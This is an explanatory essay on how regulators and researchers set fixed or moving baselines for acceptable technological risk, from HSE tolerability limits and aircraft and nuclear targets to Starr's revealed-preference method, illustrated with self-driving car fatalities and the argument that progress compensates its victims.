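# Fixed and Moving Baselines for Acceptable Technological Risk, and the Argument That Progress Compensates Its Victims

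## What makes a technology's risk acceptable, and compared with what?

Societies permit many new technologies even though they accidentally kill and injure people. The study of acceptable risk, which draws on engineering, law, economics and moral philosophy, asks how much of this harm a society should permit and on what grounds. Any answer needs a baseline, which is a level of risk to compare with the technology's own. The baseline may be a fixed number, or it may change with something else, such as the current rate of accidental death or the safety of rival products. A related argument, used since the nineteenth century, is that progress compensates the people whom technology harms, because they too live in a society that technology has made richer and healthier.

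The death of Elaine Herzberg raises both questions. On the evening of 18 March 2018, Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, when a test car operated by the ride-hailing company Uber struck and killed her. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo SUV, with an automated driving system that was still in development. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates American transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. According to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*, investigators found that the system was not designed to account for people crossing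 outside a crosswalk. The design also did not allow emergency braking once a collision was imminent. Uber relied on the human operator to step in, but she was looking towards her phone until about a second before the crash.

The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor safety procedures, weak state oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly under the influence of drugs. It also noted that federal guidance offered no way to evaluate an automated driving system. These findings explain the crash but don't settle how many such deaths a society should allow while companies develop a machine that may later save lives, or whether Herzberg's share in the benefits of technology answers any complaint that she, or her family on her behalf, could make.

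How much a death counts against self-driving software depends on the comparison, as a more recent crash shows. *Self-driving Tesla hits and kills 71-year-old pedestrian on California freeway* (*Los Angeles Times*, 2026) reported that a Tesla struck a man crossing Interstate 80 in Vallejo at about 2:35 a.m. The driver told police that the car was in self-driving mode. In a preliminary review of the dashboard video, the California Highway Patrol saw the car travelling at about 70 mph, then braking and veering left before it hit him. The investigation is still open. In the Tempe crash that killed Herzberg, the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. If it turns out that no human driver could have avoided the man in Vallejo, his death counts for little against the software in a comparison with human drivers, but as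 much as Herzberg's in a plain count of people killed by self-driving cars.

### Risk, and the people who bear it

In ordinary speech "risk" sometimes means the chance of a bad event and sometimes its gravity. In *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992), the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of workplace and industrial safety, requires an estimate of risk to specify an event, its probability and the severity of its consequences. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, also define risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. They leave benefits out of the definition and consider them only when someone decides what level of risk to accept. People can therefore agree on how dangerous a machine is but disagree about whether it is worth having. A risk threshold is a stated probability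 and severity of harm above which an activity may not go ahead.

Accidental harm is harm that nobody intended, though someone may have foreseen that it would happen. A company that tests thousands of cars can expect some crashes without knowing where or when, and the NTSB noted that failures are to be expected in a system still in development. A bystander is someone at risk from a technology that she neither operates nor chose to use. Herzberg was a bystander, and so is someone who lives beside a chemical works, even if she buys its products. HSE observed that people accept far more risk from their own activities than from other people's.

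Individual risk is the chance that a particular person, or a person in a specified position, will suffer a given harm within a given time, usually death within a year. This chance depends on the person's position. HSE gives the example of hang-gliding, where a national average risk of 1 in 20 million would be meaningless because nearly everyone included in the average never hang-glides. For industrial plants, HSE therefore calculates the risk to a hypothetical person who is a certain distance from the site or has a certain pattern of life.

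Societal risk, in the narrow sense used here, is the chance of many deaths at once. Two technologies can impose the same average individual risk but very different societal risks. In a country of 60 million people, one technology might kill 60 people every year in separate accidents, while another has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 60,000 and otherwise kills nobody. Both have an expected toll of 60 deaths a year, which is an average individual risk of 1 in a million, but few people would regard them as equivalent. Part of the reason, according to HSE, is that a very large accident also disrupts social and political life and raises questions of public accountability that scattered deaths do not. Regulators therefore estimate the chance of large accidents separately. After HSE studied the industrial installations on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary, safety improvements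 reduced the calculated chance of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties to about 1 in 5,000 a year.

### Acceptable, tolerable and accepted in fact

HSE distinguishes a "tolerable" risk from an "acceptable" one. People who find a risk acceptable are prepared to take it more or less as it is, while people who tolerate a risk live with it for some benefit, on the understanding that somebody is controlling it properly and will reduce it further where possible. In *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), HSE added that a society may be willing to tolerate a risk without every member agreeing to have it imposed on them. These meanings are still current. On a web page for its inspectors, updated in June 2025, HSE stated that it was republishing the framework with no intent to change its principles.

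In practice, people accept a risk if they go on living with it. HSE noted in 1992 that more than 5,000 traffic deaths a year did not stop the British from using the roads. Such behaviour is only weak evidence that people approve of a risk, since they may never have heard of it or may have no practical way to avoid it. Anyone who argues that a new machine is acceptable because people already live with something equally dangerous has to show that people's reasons for accepting the older danger also apply to the machine.

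A low probability of death does not by itself make a risk acceptable. Between 1994 and 1999, the yearly risk of death from gas in Great Britain, averaged over the whole population, was about 1 in 1.5 million, which HSE regarded as very low. Gas deaths still caused public concern, particularly where landlords had skipped simple safety checks to save money, and HSE responded with enforcement. In those cases, people objected to how the risk came about and who bore it.

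### Fixed and moving baselines

Background risk is the risk that people already face without the technology. HSE put the background risk of death from all causes at about 1 in 100 per year, averaged over a lifetime. Marginal risk is the risk that a new product adds to a stated baseline.

A fixed baseline is an absolute limit, such as "no more than 1 death per million people per year", that stays the same when other risks change. A moving baseline is a limit relative to something that changes, such as current death rates, the best existing system, or a competitor's product. For example, a rule that each new car must be at least as safe as the safest car on sale gets stricter as cars improve, while a rule that it must be at least as safe as the average rival gets looser if rivals become less safe.

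An invented example shows how much turns on the choice. A country of 60 million people is deciding whether to permit a new machine. Compared with a world in which nothing does the machine's job, it adds a yearly death risk of 1 in 200,000 per person. That is 5 in a million, or 300 expected deaths a year. Officials consider four rules:

- The machine may add no more than 1 death per million people per year.
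- It may add no more than 4 per cent to current accidental deaths, which stand at 250 per million per year.
- It may be no more dangerous than the older technology it replaces, which kills 4 per million per year.
- It may be no more dangerous than a competitor's machine, which kills 20 per million per year.

| Baseline | Type | Highest permitted risk, per million per year | Equivalent deaths per year | Verdict on a machine that kills 5 per million |
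|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute limit | Fixed | 1 | 60 | Fails |
| Share of accidental deaths | Moving | 10 | 600 | Passes |
| Older technology | Moving | 4 | 240 | Fails |
| Riskier competitor | Moving | 20 | 1,200 | Passes |

The machine is identical in every row. The verdict can also change over time, even if the machine and the rule stay the same. Suppose better roads and hospitals reduce accidental deaths from 250 to 100 per million. The 4 per cent allowance then falls from 10 deaths per million to 4, and the machine fails a test it used to pass. If accidental deaths instead rise to 400 per million, the allowance grows to 16, and even a machine three times as deadly would pass. The rule therefore lets a manufacturer add more risk when people already face more danger.

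Comparisons with another product also assume that the new product will replace the other. If the new machine replaces the older one, each person's risk rises from 4 in a million to 5, but if both stay in use, it rises to 9. A company may be right that its machine is four times safer than its competitor's, but if both are on the streets, a bystander still faces a combined risk of 25 in a million.

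Even a fixed limit can be applied in different ways. The machine's risk is 5 in a million and the older technology's is 4 in a million, so the machine's marginal risk is exactly 1 in a million. An advocate who applies the absolute limit to this margin can report that the machine complies, although its whole risk is five times the limit. A limit is therefore fixed in practice only if the rule also states where the measurement starts. The number also usually reflects the circumstances in which it was chosen. HSE defended 1 in a million as a guideline for very low risk partly because it is tiny compared with the background risk of 1 in 100. If the background risk fell, the guideline would not change automatically, but someone might have reason to revise it.

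Engineering methods cannot determine which row of the table should count. Koessler and colleagues point out that the choice of criterion for accepting risk may reflect an ethical viewpoint that people rarely state. The absolute limit fits the idea that everyone has a claim to a certain level of protection. The comparison with the older technology fits a concern for whether people end up safer overall. Comparing the machine with a riskier competitor is harder to justify to a bystander, unless refusing the machine would leave more of the competitor's machines in use.

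### The claim that progress repays its victims

Even a machine that passes every test will kill some people, and a defender of the machine may want to say something to them. "Compensation-by-progress argument" is a descriptive label for one reply, which has no established name. It runs as follows:

1. The technology, or technology as a whole, brings general gains.
2. The person whom it harms shares in those gains.
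3. Her share is worth at least as much as the harm or risk she bears.
4. She therefore has no further complaint.

In 2001, HSE came close to the opening steps of this argument. It wrote that electricity kills a number of people every year but saves many more through light, heat and life-support machines, and that many activities of similarly low risk together make the nation wealthier and help its people live longer. HSE used this to support treating very small risks as broadly acceptable. It did not make the claim that makes the argument controversial, which is that the family of someone electrocuted has no grounds for complaint.

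The premise about general gains has to be judged from history and forecasts. Whether the toll of earlier technologies sets a precedent for new ones depends on that premise, as does whether expected benefits can justify a risk of catastrophe from AI. The gains must also be measured against their own baseline. Uber had switched off the Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them, and after the crash it made them available while its own system was driving. Herzberg's complaint could be that any benefits of automated cars were available with those safety features left on.

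The argument that progress compensates its victims assumes that they share in the gains and that their share is worth enough to make up for the harm. HSE gives the example of a dam, which endangers the people nearby while its benefits reach people further away. Those nearby may get some share of the benefits, though perhaps not one that matches their risk. Any share they do receive is actual compensation, meaning a payment or benefit that reaches the harmed person. Economists also use a test of hypothetical compensation, named after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, which requires only that the gainers could pay the losers and still be better off, not that they actually pay. A project can pass this test even if its victims receive nothing, so passing it does not establish that they share in the gains.

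The argument that progress compensates people for "harm or risk" is also much easier to defend for the risk than for a death. Suppose the invented machine lowers everyone's yearly risk of death from other causes by 20 in a million but adds a risk of 5 in a million. Everyone is then better off ex ante, judged by their prospects beforehand, because their yearly risk falls by 15 in a million. An ex post judgement, based on what happens to each person, must also count the roughly 300 people a year who die in accidents with the machine and receive none of its later benefits.

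The conclusion follows from the premises only if we also assume that a benefit of equal worth cancels a complaint, even when the victim never agreed to the exchange and somebody could cheaply have prevented the harm. Deciding who should pay when AI accidents harm outsiders tests this assumption in practice, since a court that awards damages to a bystander's family treats the complaint as still valid.

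Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, makes it harder to say how much harm is acceptable, because the harm could affect everyone. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan describe a potential for irreversible, large-scale harm that crosses national borders and is difficult to predict. Frontier AI also makes it harder to judge the argument that progress compensates its victims. The promised gain is so large that it might seem to outweigh almost any risk, but a sufficiently bad accident would leave nobody to receive it.

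## How do safety regulators set their baselines, and do those baselines move?

Regulators publish both fixed and moving limits. Officials usually based the fixed limits on the measured level of a risk people already faced, such as the death rate of miners or the accident rate of airliners, and did not update them when that risk later changed. Many fixed limits are therefore past values of a moving baseline. In Britain, a legal duty to keep reducing risk below the limit often has more effect than the limit itself.

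### Britain's limits for workers and the public

HSE set its upper limit for workers, a 1 in 1,000 risk of death per year, by looking at the most dangerous jobs that large numbers of people did, such as offshore oil work, coal-face mining and roofing. It judged that about 1 in 1,000 was the most that any substantial group of British workers ordinarily accepted, and that only fishermen and small groups such as divers, helicopter pilots and demolition workers ran a higher risk. The method assumes that workers who do a dangerous job find the danger tolerable, which is doubtful for a miner who has no other work available.

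HSE set a limit ten times stricter for members of the public living near a large industrial plant than for workers, at a 1 in 10,000 risk of death per year. It gave little argument for the factor of ten, but noted that the result happened to equal the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. Road deaths in Great Britain have since fallen from more than 5,000 a year to about 1,600 in 2024, a risk of roughly 1 in 40,000. If HSE had tied its limit to the risk of dying on the roads, the limit would now be about four times stricter.

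New nuclear power stations have a tighter benchmark of 1 in 100,000. Michael Barnes, who led the public inquiry into a proposed station at Hinkley Point, suggested the figure, and HSE adopted it, reasoning that new stations could broadly achieve it. Barnes also wanted an average risk of no more than 1 in 5,000 for workers at a plant. HSE declined to make this a standard of tolerability because an operator could meet it by including more office staff in the average.

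At the lower end, HSE treats a yearly risk of 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. In 1992 it compared this with the risk of being electrocuted at home, which does not lead people to change how they live.

HSE has a separate criterion for large accidents. In 2001 it proposed that an accident killing 50 or more people at a single major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 per year. The criterion comes from Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary, where ministers judged the risk that remained after safety improvements to be just tolerable. HSE turned that local judgement into a general guideline, but cautioned that it might not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

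HSE acknowledged that its upper limits for individuals "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the yearly risk of death was about 1 in 13,000 in farming, hunting, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing), 1 in 15,000 in mining and quarrying, and 1 in 21,000 in construction. These averages make the limit of 1 in 1,000 look looser than it is, because HSE derived it from the most exposed groups within such industries, and a roofer faces a higher risk than the average construction worker. Even so, an employer in most workplaces could let risks rise several times over without reaching the limit. HSE explained that it had derived the limits for the activities that are hardest to control and called them guidelines to be interpreted with common sense.

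The Office for Nuclear Regulation, Britain's nuclear safety regulator, still places tolerability "at the heart" of its framework. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues note in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that other industries also use the 2001 document widely.

Parliament and regulators can change a fixed limit. In January 2000, for example, the annual limit on radiation dose fell from 50 to 20 millisieverts for workers and from 5 to 1 for the public, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (2002), the record of Parliament. The limits fell because scientists had concluded that a given dose causes more cancers than they had previously thought. A change in background risk would not have affected the limits.

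### One in a billion for aircraft systems

Regulators who certify large aircraft require any failure that would be catastrophic, generally meaning one that destroys the aircraft and kills many of those on board, to be "extremely improbable". In numbers this means no more than about 1 in a billion per flight hour. Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency explains where the figure comes from:

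1. Past records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes.
2. About 10 per cent of these accidents resulted from failures of the aircraft's systems, which gives one per 10 million flight hours.
3. Regulators decided that the systems of a new design should do no worse than this.
4. To give engineers a target for each failure, regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and shared the allowance equally among them.

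The calculation is therefore 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹. It starts from the safety of the aircraft that were flying when regulators made it. If serious accidents are now ten times rarer per hour flown, the same steps would give 10⁻¹⁰. But the target has stayed at 10⁻⁹, and the US Federal Aviation Administration kept that figure when it revised its rules on aircraft systems in 2024.

The guidance describes the assumption of 100 failure conditions as arbitrary, but the protection the target gives depends on it. An aircraft with 300 such conditions, each only just meeting the target, would have three catastrophic system failures per 10 million hours, three times the historical rate. A limit per flight hour also permits more accidents as people fly more. At one catastrophic system failure per 10 million hours, a world fleet flying 10 million hours a year would average one such accident a year, and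 a fleet flying 100 million hours would average ten.

Besides meeting the numerical limit, designers must ensure that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely they calculate that failure to be. This guards against errors in the calculation, since nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours before it enters service.

In 2015, European railway law adopted the same figure, which began as a summary of airliners' safety record. It applies per hour of operation to failures of technical systems that could lead directly to an accident with multiple deaths.

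### One in a million over a lifetime

American regulators of food and chemicals often use "one in a million" to mean something much stricter than HSE does. Their figure is the added chance of cancer over a lifetime, conventionally 70 years. Spread evenly, that is about 1 in 70 million per year, whereas HSE's broadly acceptable level is 1 in a million per year.

This limit began as a working definition of "virtual safety", not as a measurement of any existing risk. In 1961 Nathan Mantel and Ray Bryan, of the US National Cancer Institute, suggested a lifetime risk of 1 in 100 million. The Food and Drug Administration proposed that figure in 1973 for traces of cancer-causing animal drugs in meat. In 1977 it settled on 1 in a million, having decided that the stricter level restricted drug use too much for little gain in public health. Officials thus relaxed the limit a hundredfold before fixing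 it.

Regulators also don't apply the one-in-a-million standard uniformly. When the US Environmental Protection Agency cleans up contaminated land, it generally accepts lifetime cancer risks between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, so one in a million is only the strict end of a range. Estimates of one in a million are also usually upper bounds. According to teaching material from the Open University, the true risk is probably much lower and could be zero. It is therefore misleading to compare these estimates directly with HSE's figures for mining or traffic, which come from counts of actual deaths.

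About one American in five dies of cancer, or 200,000 in every million, and the rule would permit one more. But the rule applies to each substance separately. A person exposed to 1,000 substances, each at the limit, would have an added lifetime risk of about 1 in 1,000. The total added risk can therefore grow even if no limit changes.

### Two railway rules that follow existing risks

European railway engineers have used two openly relative rules. The first, minimum endogenous mortality, starts from the death rate of the age group least likely to die, which in developed countries is children aged about 5 to 15. A 1999 European railway standard put this rate at 2 in 10,000 per year. The standard's explanation refers to deaths connected with technology, such as those from transport, machinery and sport, and leaves out illness, although people often call the rate the natural death rate of the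 young.

A new transport system must not add significantly to this rate. To quantify "significantly", engineers assume that each person is exposed to about 20 technical systems at once and allow each system one-twentieth of the total. The limit is then 2 in 10,000 divided by 20, or 1 in 100,000 per person per year. Because the limit is based on the safest age group, it is even smaller relative to the death rates of other groups. A 60-year-old is far more likely to die in a given year than a ten-year-old, but the same limit applies to both.

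In principle, this limit tightens as childhood becomes safer. In western Europe the yearly death rate at these ages is now below 1 in 10,000, even with illness included, so recalculating the limit would lower it to 1 in 200,000 or less. Engineers still quote 1 in 100,000, so in practice the baseline has stayed fixed.

The second rule is the French GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("overall at least as good"). A new rail system must be at least as safe overall as an equivalent existing one. The word "overall" lets a designer trade one danger for another. For example, a driverless metro could have more door injuries than the existing line if a reduction in collisions made up for them.

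GAMAB compares each new system with an existing reference system, not a fixed number. The new system can then become the reference for the next, so the baseline tightens whenever a designer does better than required and otherwise stays the same. The requirement is easy to meet if a developer may choose an old and dangerous line as the reference. Measuring risk per passenger-kilometre also allows total deaths to rise. If a line has 2 deaths per billion passenger-kilometres and its replacement has the same rate but carries five times the traffic, deaths rise fivefold and the new line still passes.

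### The American nuclear safety goals

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began work on safety goals after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, published in 2025, sets out how the goals developed. The final policy of 1986 contains two goals in words. People near a plant should bear no significant additional risk to life and health, and the risks to society should be comparable to or less than those of "viable competing technologies" for generating electricity, without adding significantly to other societal risks. The commission attached two numerical objectives:

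- The average risk of prompt death from a reactor accident, for someone within a mile of the plant, should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk of prompt death from other accidents to which Americans are generally exposed.
- The risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation, for people within 10 miles, should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

The commission chose 0.1 per cent as a level low enough that people living nearby would have no special cause for concern. It added that a risk above this level would not necessarily be significant. Some in the industry had argued for 1 per cent. The distance over which risk is averaged also affects how strict the goal is. The 1983 version averaged the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles, so the tiny risks of many distant people could offset the higher risks of those nearby. The 1986 version cut the distance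 to 10 miles.

Neither objective mentions a competing technology. An advisory committee's trial proposal in 1980 came closer to comparing nuclear power with coal. It estimated that pollution from a coal plant kills 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours generated, and proposed a limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths from a nuclear plant for the same output. The commission instead held that 0.1 per cent reflected both of its qualitative goals. As a result, if cleaner power stations replace coal, the second goal becomes more demanding but the numerical objectives don't change.

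The objective for prompt deaths moves with the accidental death rate. The table applies the 0.1 per cent to national figures from the US National Center for Health Statistics, which are rounded here.

| Year | Accidental deaths in the US | Deaths per million people | Permitted risk from a reactor, per million per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 95,000 | 395 | 0.40 |
| 2023 | 223,000 | 665 | 0.67 |
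| 2024 | 197,000 | 580 | 0.58 |

Between 1986 and 2023 the permitted risk rose by about two-thirds. The same reactor, exposing its neighbours to a risk of 0.5 in a million, would have failed in 1986 and passed in 2023. Accidental poisonings, most of them drug overdoses, accounted for nearly all of the increase. They killed about 6,000 people in 1986 and about 100,000 in 2023. Excluding them, the accidental death rate was about 370 per million in both years, so the permitted risk would have stayed at 0.37 in a million. Overdose deaths fell in 2024, which lowered the permitted risk.

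Official statistics count most overdoses as accidents, so an analyst who used the published total would include them, though the wording also allows the reading that overdoses are not accidents to which Americans are "generally exposed". The cancer objective has been steadier. Cancer killed about 1,950 Americans per million in 1986 and 1,830 in 2023, so the permitted risk fell from 1.9 to 1.8 in a million. Adjusted for the ageing of the population, the cancer death rate fell by about a third, and a goal based on the adjusted rate would have tightened by the same proportion.

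In practice, this movement has had little effect. Analysts commonly use fixed values for both objectives, 0.5 in a million for prompt death and 2 in a million for cancer, based on rounded death rates from the 1980s. NRC staff also rely on engineering targets that contain no death rate. The main ones are a frequency of severe core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year and, if the core is damaged, a chance of no more than 1 in 10 that the containment fails. The 1986 policy also suggested that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years.

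These targets stand in for the health objectives, and they can be much stricter. When NRC staff tried to define a "large release" in 1993, they found that any definition would make the one-in-a-million guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives. With the commission's approval, they stopped trying to define the term and kept the targets for core damage and containment. An earlier review had found that a sample of plants did better than the health objectives required. A plant that already does better than required gains nothing when overdoses raise the permitted risk from 0.40 to 0.67.

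The engineering targets therefore keep the drift from affecting reactor design, but the policy still contains it. The advisory committee recommended that each stand-in be consistent with the objective above it and not so strict that it amounts to a new policy, and the commission told its staff to keep these guidelines in mind. Someone who wanted looser targets could use a rising accident rate to argue that the present ones are too strict. The targets also measure damage to equipment, and the same frequency of core damage can mean very different risks to the neighbours depending on how much radiation escapes and how quickly people can leave.

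The targets are not licensing limits either. The commission stated in 1990 that its staff should not use such quantitative objectives as licensing standards, because the uncertainties in the calculations were too great. William Travers, then the agency's senior staff official, wrote in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (2001) that the 1986 policy "was not a regulation". The NRC has used the policy mainly as a guide for judging whether its rules are strict enough and whether to order improvements at existing plants. Behrens and Özcan, however, describe American operators as having to demonstrate that they meet the figures for core damage and large releases.

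### As low as reasonably practicable

When a risk falls between HSE's upper limit and its broadly acceptable level, British law requires whoever creates it to make it "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The courts gave the phrase its meaning in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when the side of an underground roadway collapsed. An employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

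The duty can tighten when safety equipment gets cheaper. Suppose a chemical company values preventing one death at £2 million and treats a cost as grossly disproportionate when it exceeds three times the benefit. A gas detector that would prevent one death over its working life costs £10 million. The company need not buy it, because the ceiling is £6 million. Five years later the price has fallen to £5 million, and the company must now install the detector, although neither the danger at the plant nor HSE's numerical limit has changed.

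For this reason HSE expects companies to review tolerable risks periodically, in case new knowledge or techniques have made further reductions practicable. It also expects them to follow recognised good practice as a minimum, whatever their own risk estimates. A new technique can become a fixed rule, as happened in the pottery industry. Glazes made with raw lead compounds once poisoned many workers. Manufacturers then developed glazes that contained less lead, or in which the lead was fused into glass so that the body absorbed less of it. These glazes became accepted good practice, and the law later made them compulsory.

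The duty is limited by what a company knows about its risks and how honestly it estimates the cost of reducing them. ALARP also puts no ceiling on risk. A dangerous activity can satisfy the test if every available precaution is very expensive, so HSE combines the test with an upper limit.

The history of a stricter wording in European medical device regulation suggests why cost is hard to exclude. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, recount that the European Commission insisted that manufacturers reduce risks "as far as possible", regardless of economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices complained that they no longer knew where risk reduction could stop, and some consultants advised manufacturers to keep their cost calculations in a separate document. In practice, manufacturers came to show compliance by using "state of the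 art" safety measures, which seems to mean current good practice in the industry. This baseline also moves, but manufacturers determine how quickly.

The United States may soon drop the duty to reduce radiation exposure below its fixed limits. That duty, to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), is a close relative of ALARP. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to delete the ALARA language from its rules while keeping its existing dose limits, according to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026). NRC (2026) presented the change as a modernisation that reaffirms current safety standards. Edwin Lyman, quoted in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026), objected that the change would allow higher exposures "just to save the nuclear industry money".

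The American limit for workers would stay at 50 millisieverts a year, the figure that Britain abandoned in 2000. In 1992, when Britain still had that limit, HSE reported that average doses at British nuclear installations were 1 to 5 millisieverts. If American doses are similarly far below the limit, they could rise several times over without breaching it. Whether they would rise depends on how far operators would keep up their present precautions without the ALARA duty. The public could comment on the proposal until 31 August 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA From Radiation Protection Rules* (2026).

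## Does the toll of earlier technologies set a precedent for new ones?

Regulators who based a limit on death rates in mining or air travel assumed that society had accepted those deaths. In 1969 Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), tried to turn this assumption into a general method. If a society has lived with cars, aircraft and power stations for decades, its accident records might show how much risk it accepts for a given benefit, and so help predict what it will accept from a new technology. People who argue that it is acceptable for AI to kill some people because earlier technologies did, and were worth it, rely on a similar assumption.

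### Starr's exchange rate between risk and benefit

Starr, in *Social benefit versus technological risk* (1969), held that society arrives at acceptable balances between benefit and harm by trial, error and later correction. He measured risk as deaths per person per hour of exposure, which let him compare an hour of skiing with an hour of flying. He measured benefit in dollars per participant per year. For voluntary activities he used the amount participants spent, and for involuntary ones he estimated how much the activity added to a person's income. He put the benefit of electricity, for example, at about $1,000 per person per year, nearly a quarter of American output per head at the time.

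When Starr plotted risk against benefit, accepted risk seemed to rise with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about 8 times the risk for twice the benefit. For the same benefit, they accepted about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities as from involuntary ones.

Starr also suggested that people judge other risks against the risk of dying from disease, which was about 1 in a million per hour, or roughly 1 in 114 over a year. As nearly all Americans began using cars, the hourly risk of car travel settled just below this level, and Starr thought this probably reflected a real judgement by society. This baseline moves, since better medicine would lower it.

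Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist, attacked the method in a *Washington Post* column in January 1970. Starr had counted four deaths a year for each conventional power station of a million kilowatts. By Lederberg's account, Starr then used this toll as a criterion for nuclear power. If a nuclear accident caused 10 fatal cancers among a million people, a station could have such an accident every two and a half years and still match the conventional toll. The owners would want their investment to last at least 30 years, so the risk to their money would limit accidents more strictly than the risk to the public.

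Lederberg replied that nobody knew whether the fallout would cause 5 cancers or 500. By the same arithmetic, an accident would be acceptable every 15 months if it caused 5 cancers, and every 125 years if it caused 500. The calculation also left out injuries to unborn children and genetic mutations. He added that he could pay for safer wiring to protect himself from ordinary electricity, but did not know where he could emigrate to escape a nuclear accident. He wanted the sponsors of an untried technology, not the public, to bear its risk.

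Starr protested in a 1970 letter that he had described past trade-offs and had not advocated nuclear power or any standard of social value. He called the analysis approximate and exploratory. He wrote that the power station example was meant to show that protecting an investment can require more safety than the public demands. On this reading, the paper doesn't justify imposing new risks. But even its description of the past is sound only if the patterns it reports are real.

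### Reworking the numbers

Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, tested the patterns on Starr's own data. They started with his evidence from mining, where accident rates rose with roughly the cube of the hourly wage. However, a miner's wage mostly pays for work, and only a small part of it pays for danger. When they subtracted $2.00 an hour as the wage for basic services, accident rates rose linearly with the remainder.

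The apparent relationship between risk and pay depends on whether the part of the wage that isn't payment for danger is subtracted first. Suppose one mine pays $2.50 an hour, and another pays $4.00 and has four times as many accidents. The second wage is 1.6 times the first, and 1.6 cubed is about 4, so risk appears to rise with the cube of the wage. If $2.00 of each wage isn't payment for danger, the remainder rises from $0.50 to $2.00, which is also a factor of four, so risk is proportional to the payment for danger. Wages don't track danger reliably in any case. Larger coal mines generally paid more than smaller ones, although the smaller mines had more accidents.

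Otway and Cohen then fitted curves to Starr's wider set of activities. For voluntary activities, risk rose with the 1.8 power of benefit, so doubling the benefit multiplied the risk by about 3.5. For involuntary activities, risk rose with about the sixth power, so doubling the benefit multiplied it by about 64. The involuntary curve had only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Natural hazards bring no benefit, so Starr had placed that point arbitrarily. The fitted curves also crossed, so the ratio between voluntary and involuntary risks was not a constant 1,000.

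With three usable points, a single estimate can change the result. Otway and Cohen showed that another reasonable method gives electricity a value of about $100 per person instead of $1,000. If accepted risk rises with the cube of the benefit, a tenfold error in the benefit becomes a thousandfold error in the accepted risk. If electricity lay exactly on Starr's involuntary curve at $1,000, lowering its value to $100 would put it on his voluntary curve. The uncertainty about this one benefit is therefore at least as large as the whole gap between the two kinds of risk.

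Otway and Cohen also questioned the inference that cars spread because their risk had fallen to an acceptable level. Car use grew about sevenfold while real disposable income grew about fourfold, so people may have taken to cars because they could afford them. Otway and Cohen agreed that people care about whether they can control or avoid a risk, but doubted that anyone could derive a simple formula for acceptance from accident statistics.

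### Asking people directly

Accident records also don't show whether people approved of the risks they bore. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues published a survey that asked people directly. The 76 respondents were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, a civic organisation, and members' husbands. For each of 30 activities and technologies, including skiing, vaccination and nuclear power, they said whether the risk was too high, acceptable, or lower than it needed to be, and by what factor it should change. The researchers defined an acceptable risk as one where further safety would not be worth its cost, so respondents could not just ask for no risk at all.

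Half of the judgements were that an activity should be safer, 40 per cent that its present risk was acceptable, and 10 per cent that it could be riskier. The respondents therefore did not generally believe that society had already found acceptable balances by trial and error. They partly agreed with Starr, in that they would accept somewhat more risk from activities they saw as more beneficial. The correlation was weak, at 0.31 to 0.42 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The risks they thought they actually faced showed little relation to benefit.

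Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the survey in 2013 with 75 Americans whom they recruited online.

| Judgement of present risk | 1978 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Should be safer | 50% | 25.8% |
| Acceptable | 40% | 66.4% |
| Could be riskier | 10% | 7.7% |

Fox-Glassman and Weber thought the change most likely occurred because many of the risks had really fallen, which would fit Starr's idea of gradual correction. But the two groups of respondents differed, and the earlier one may have had stricter standards. The weak link between benefit and acceptable risk also disappeared in 2013.

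Cars remained an exception. The 2013 respondents wanted them to be about five to eight times safer, even though the American death rate per mile had fallen by about two-thirds since 1978. Survey answers are also an imperfect standard. Respondents rated handguns the most dangerous item on the list, yet on average asked for almost no reduction in the risk, and they disagreed widely about how much each risk should change.

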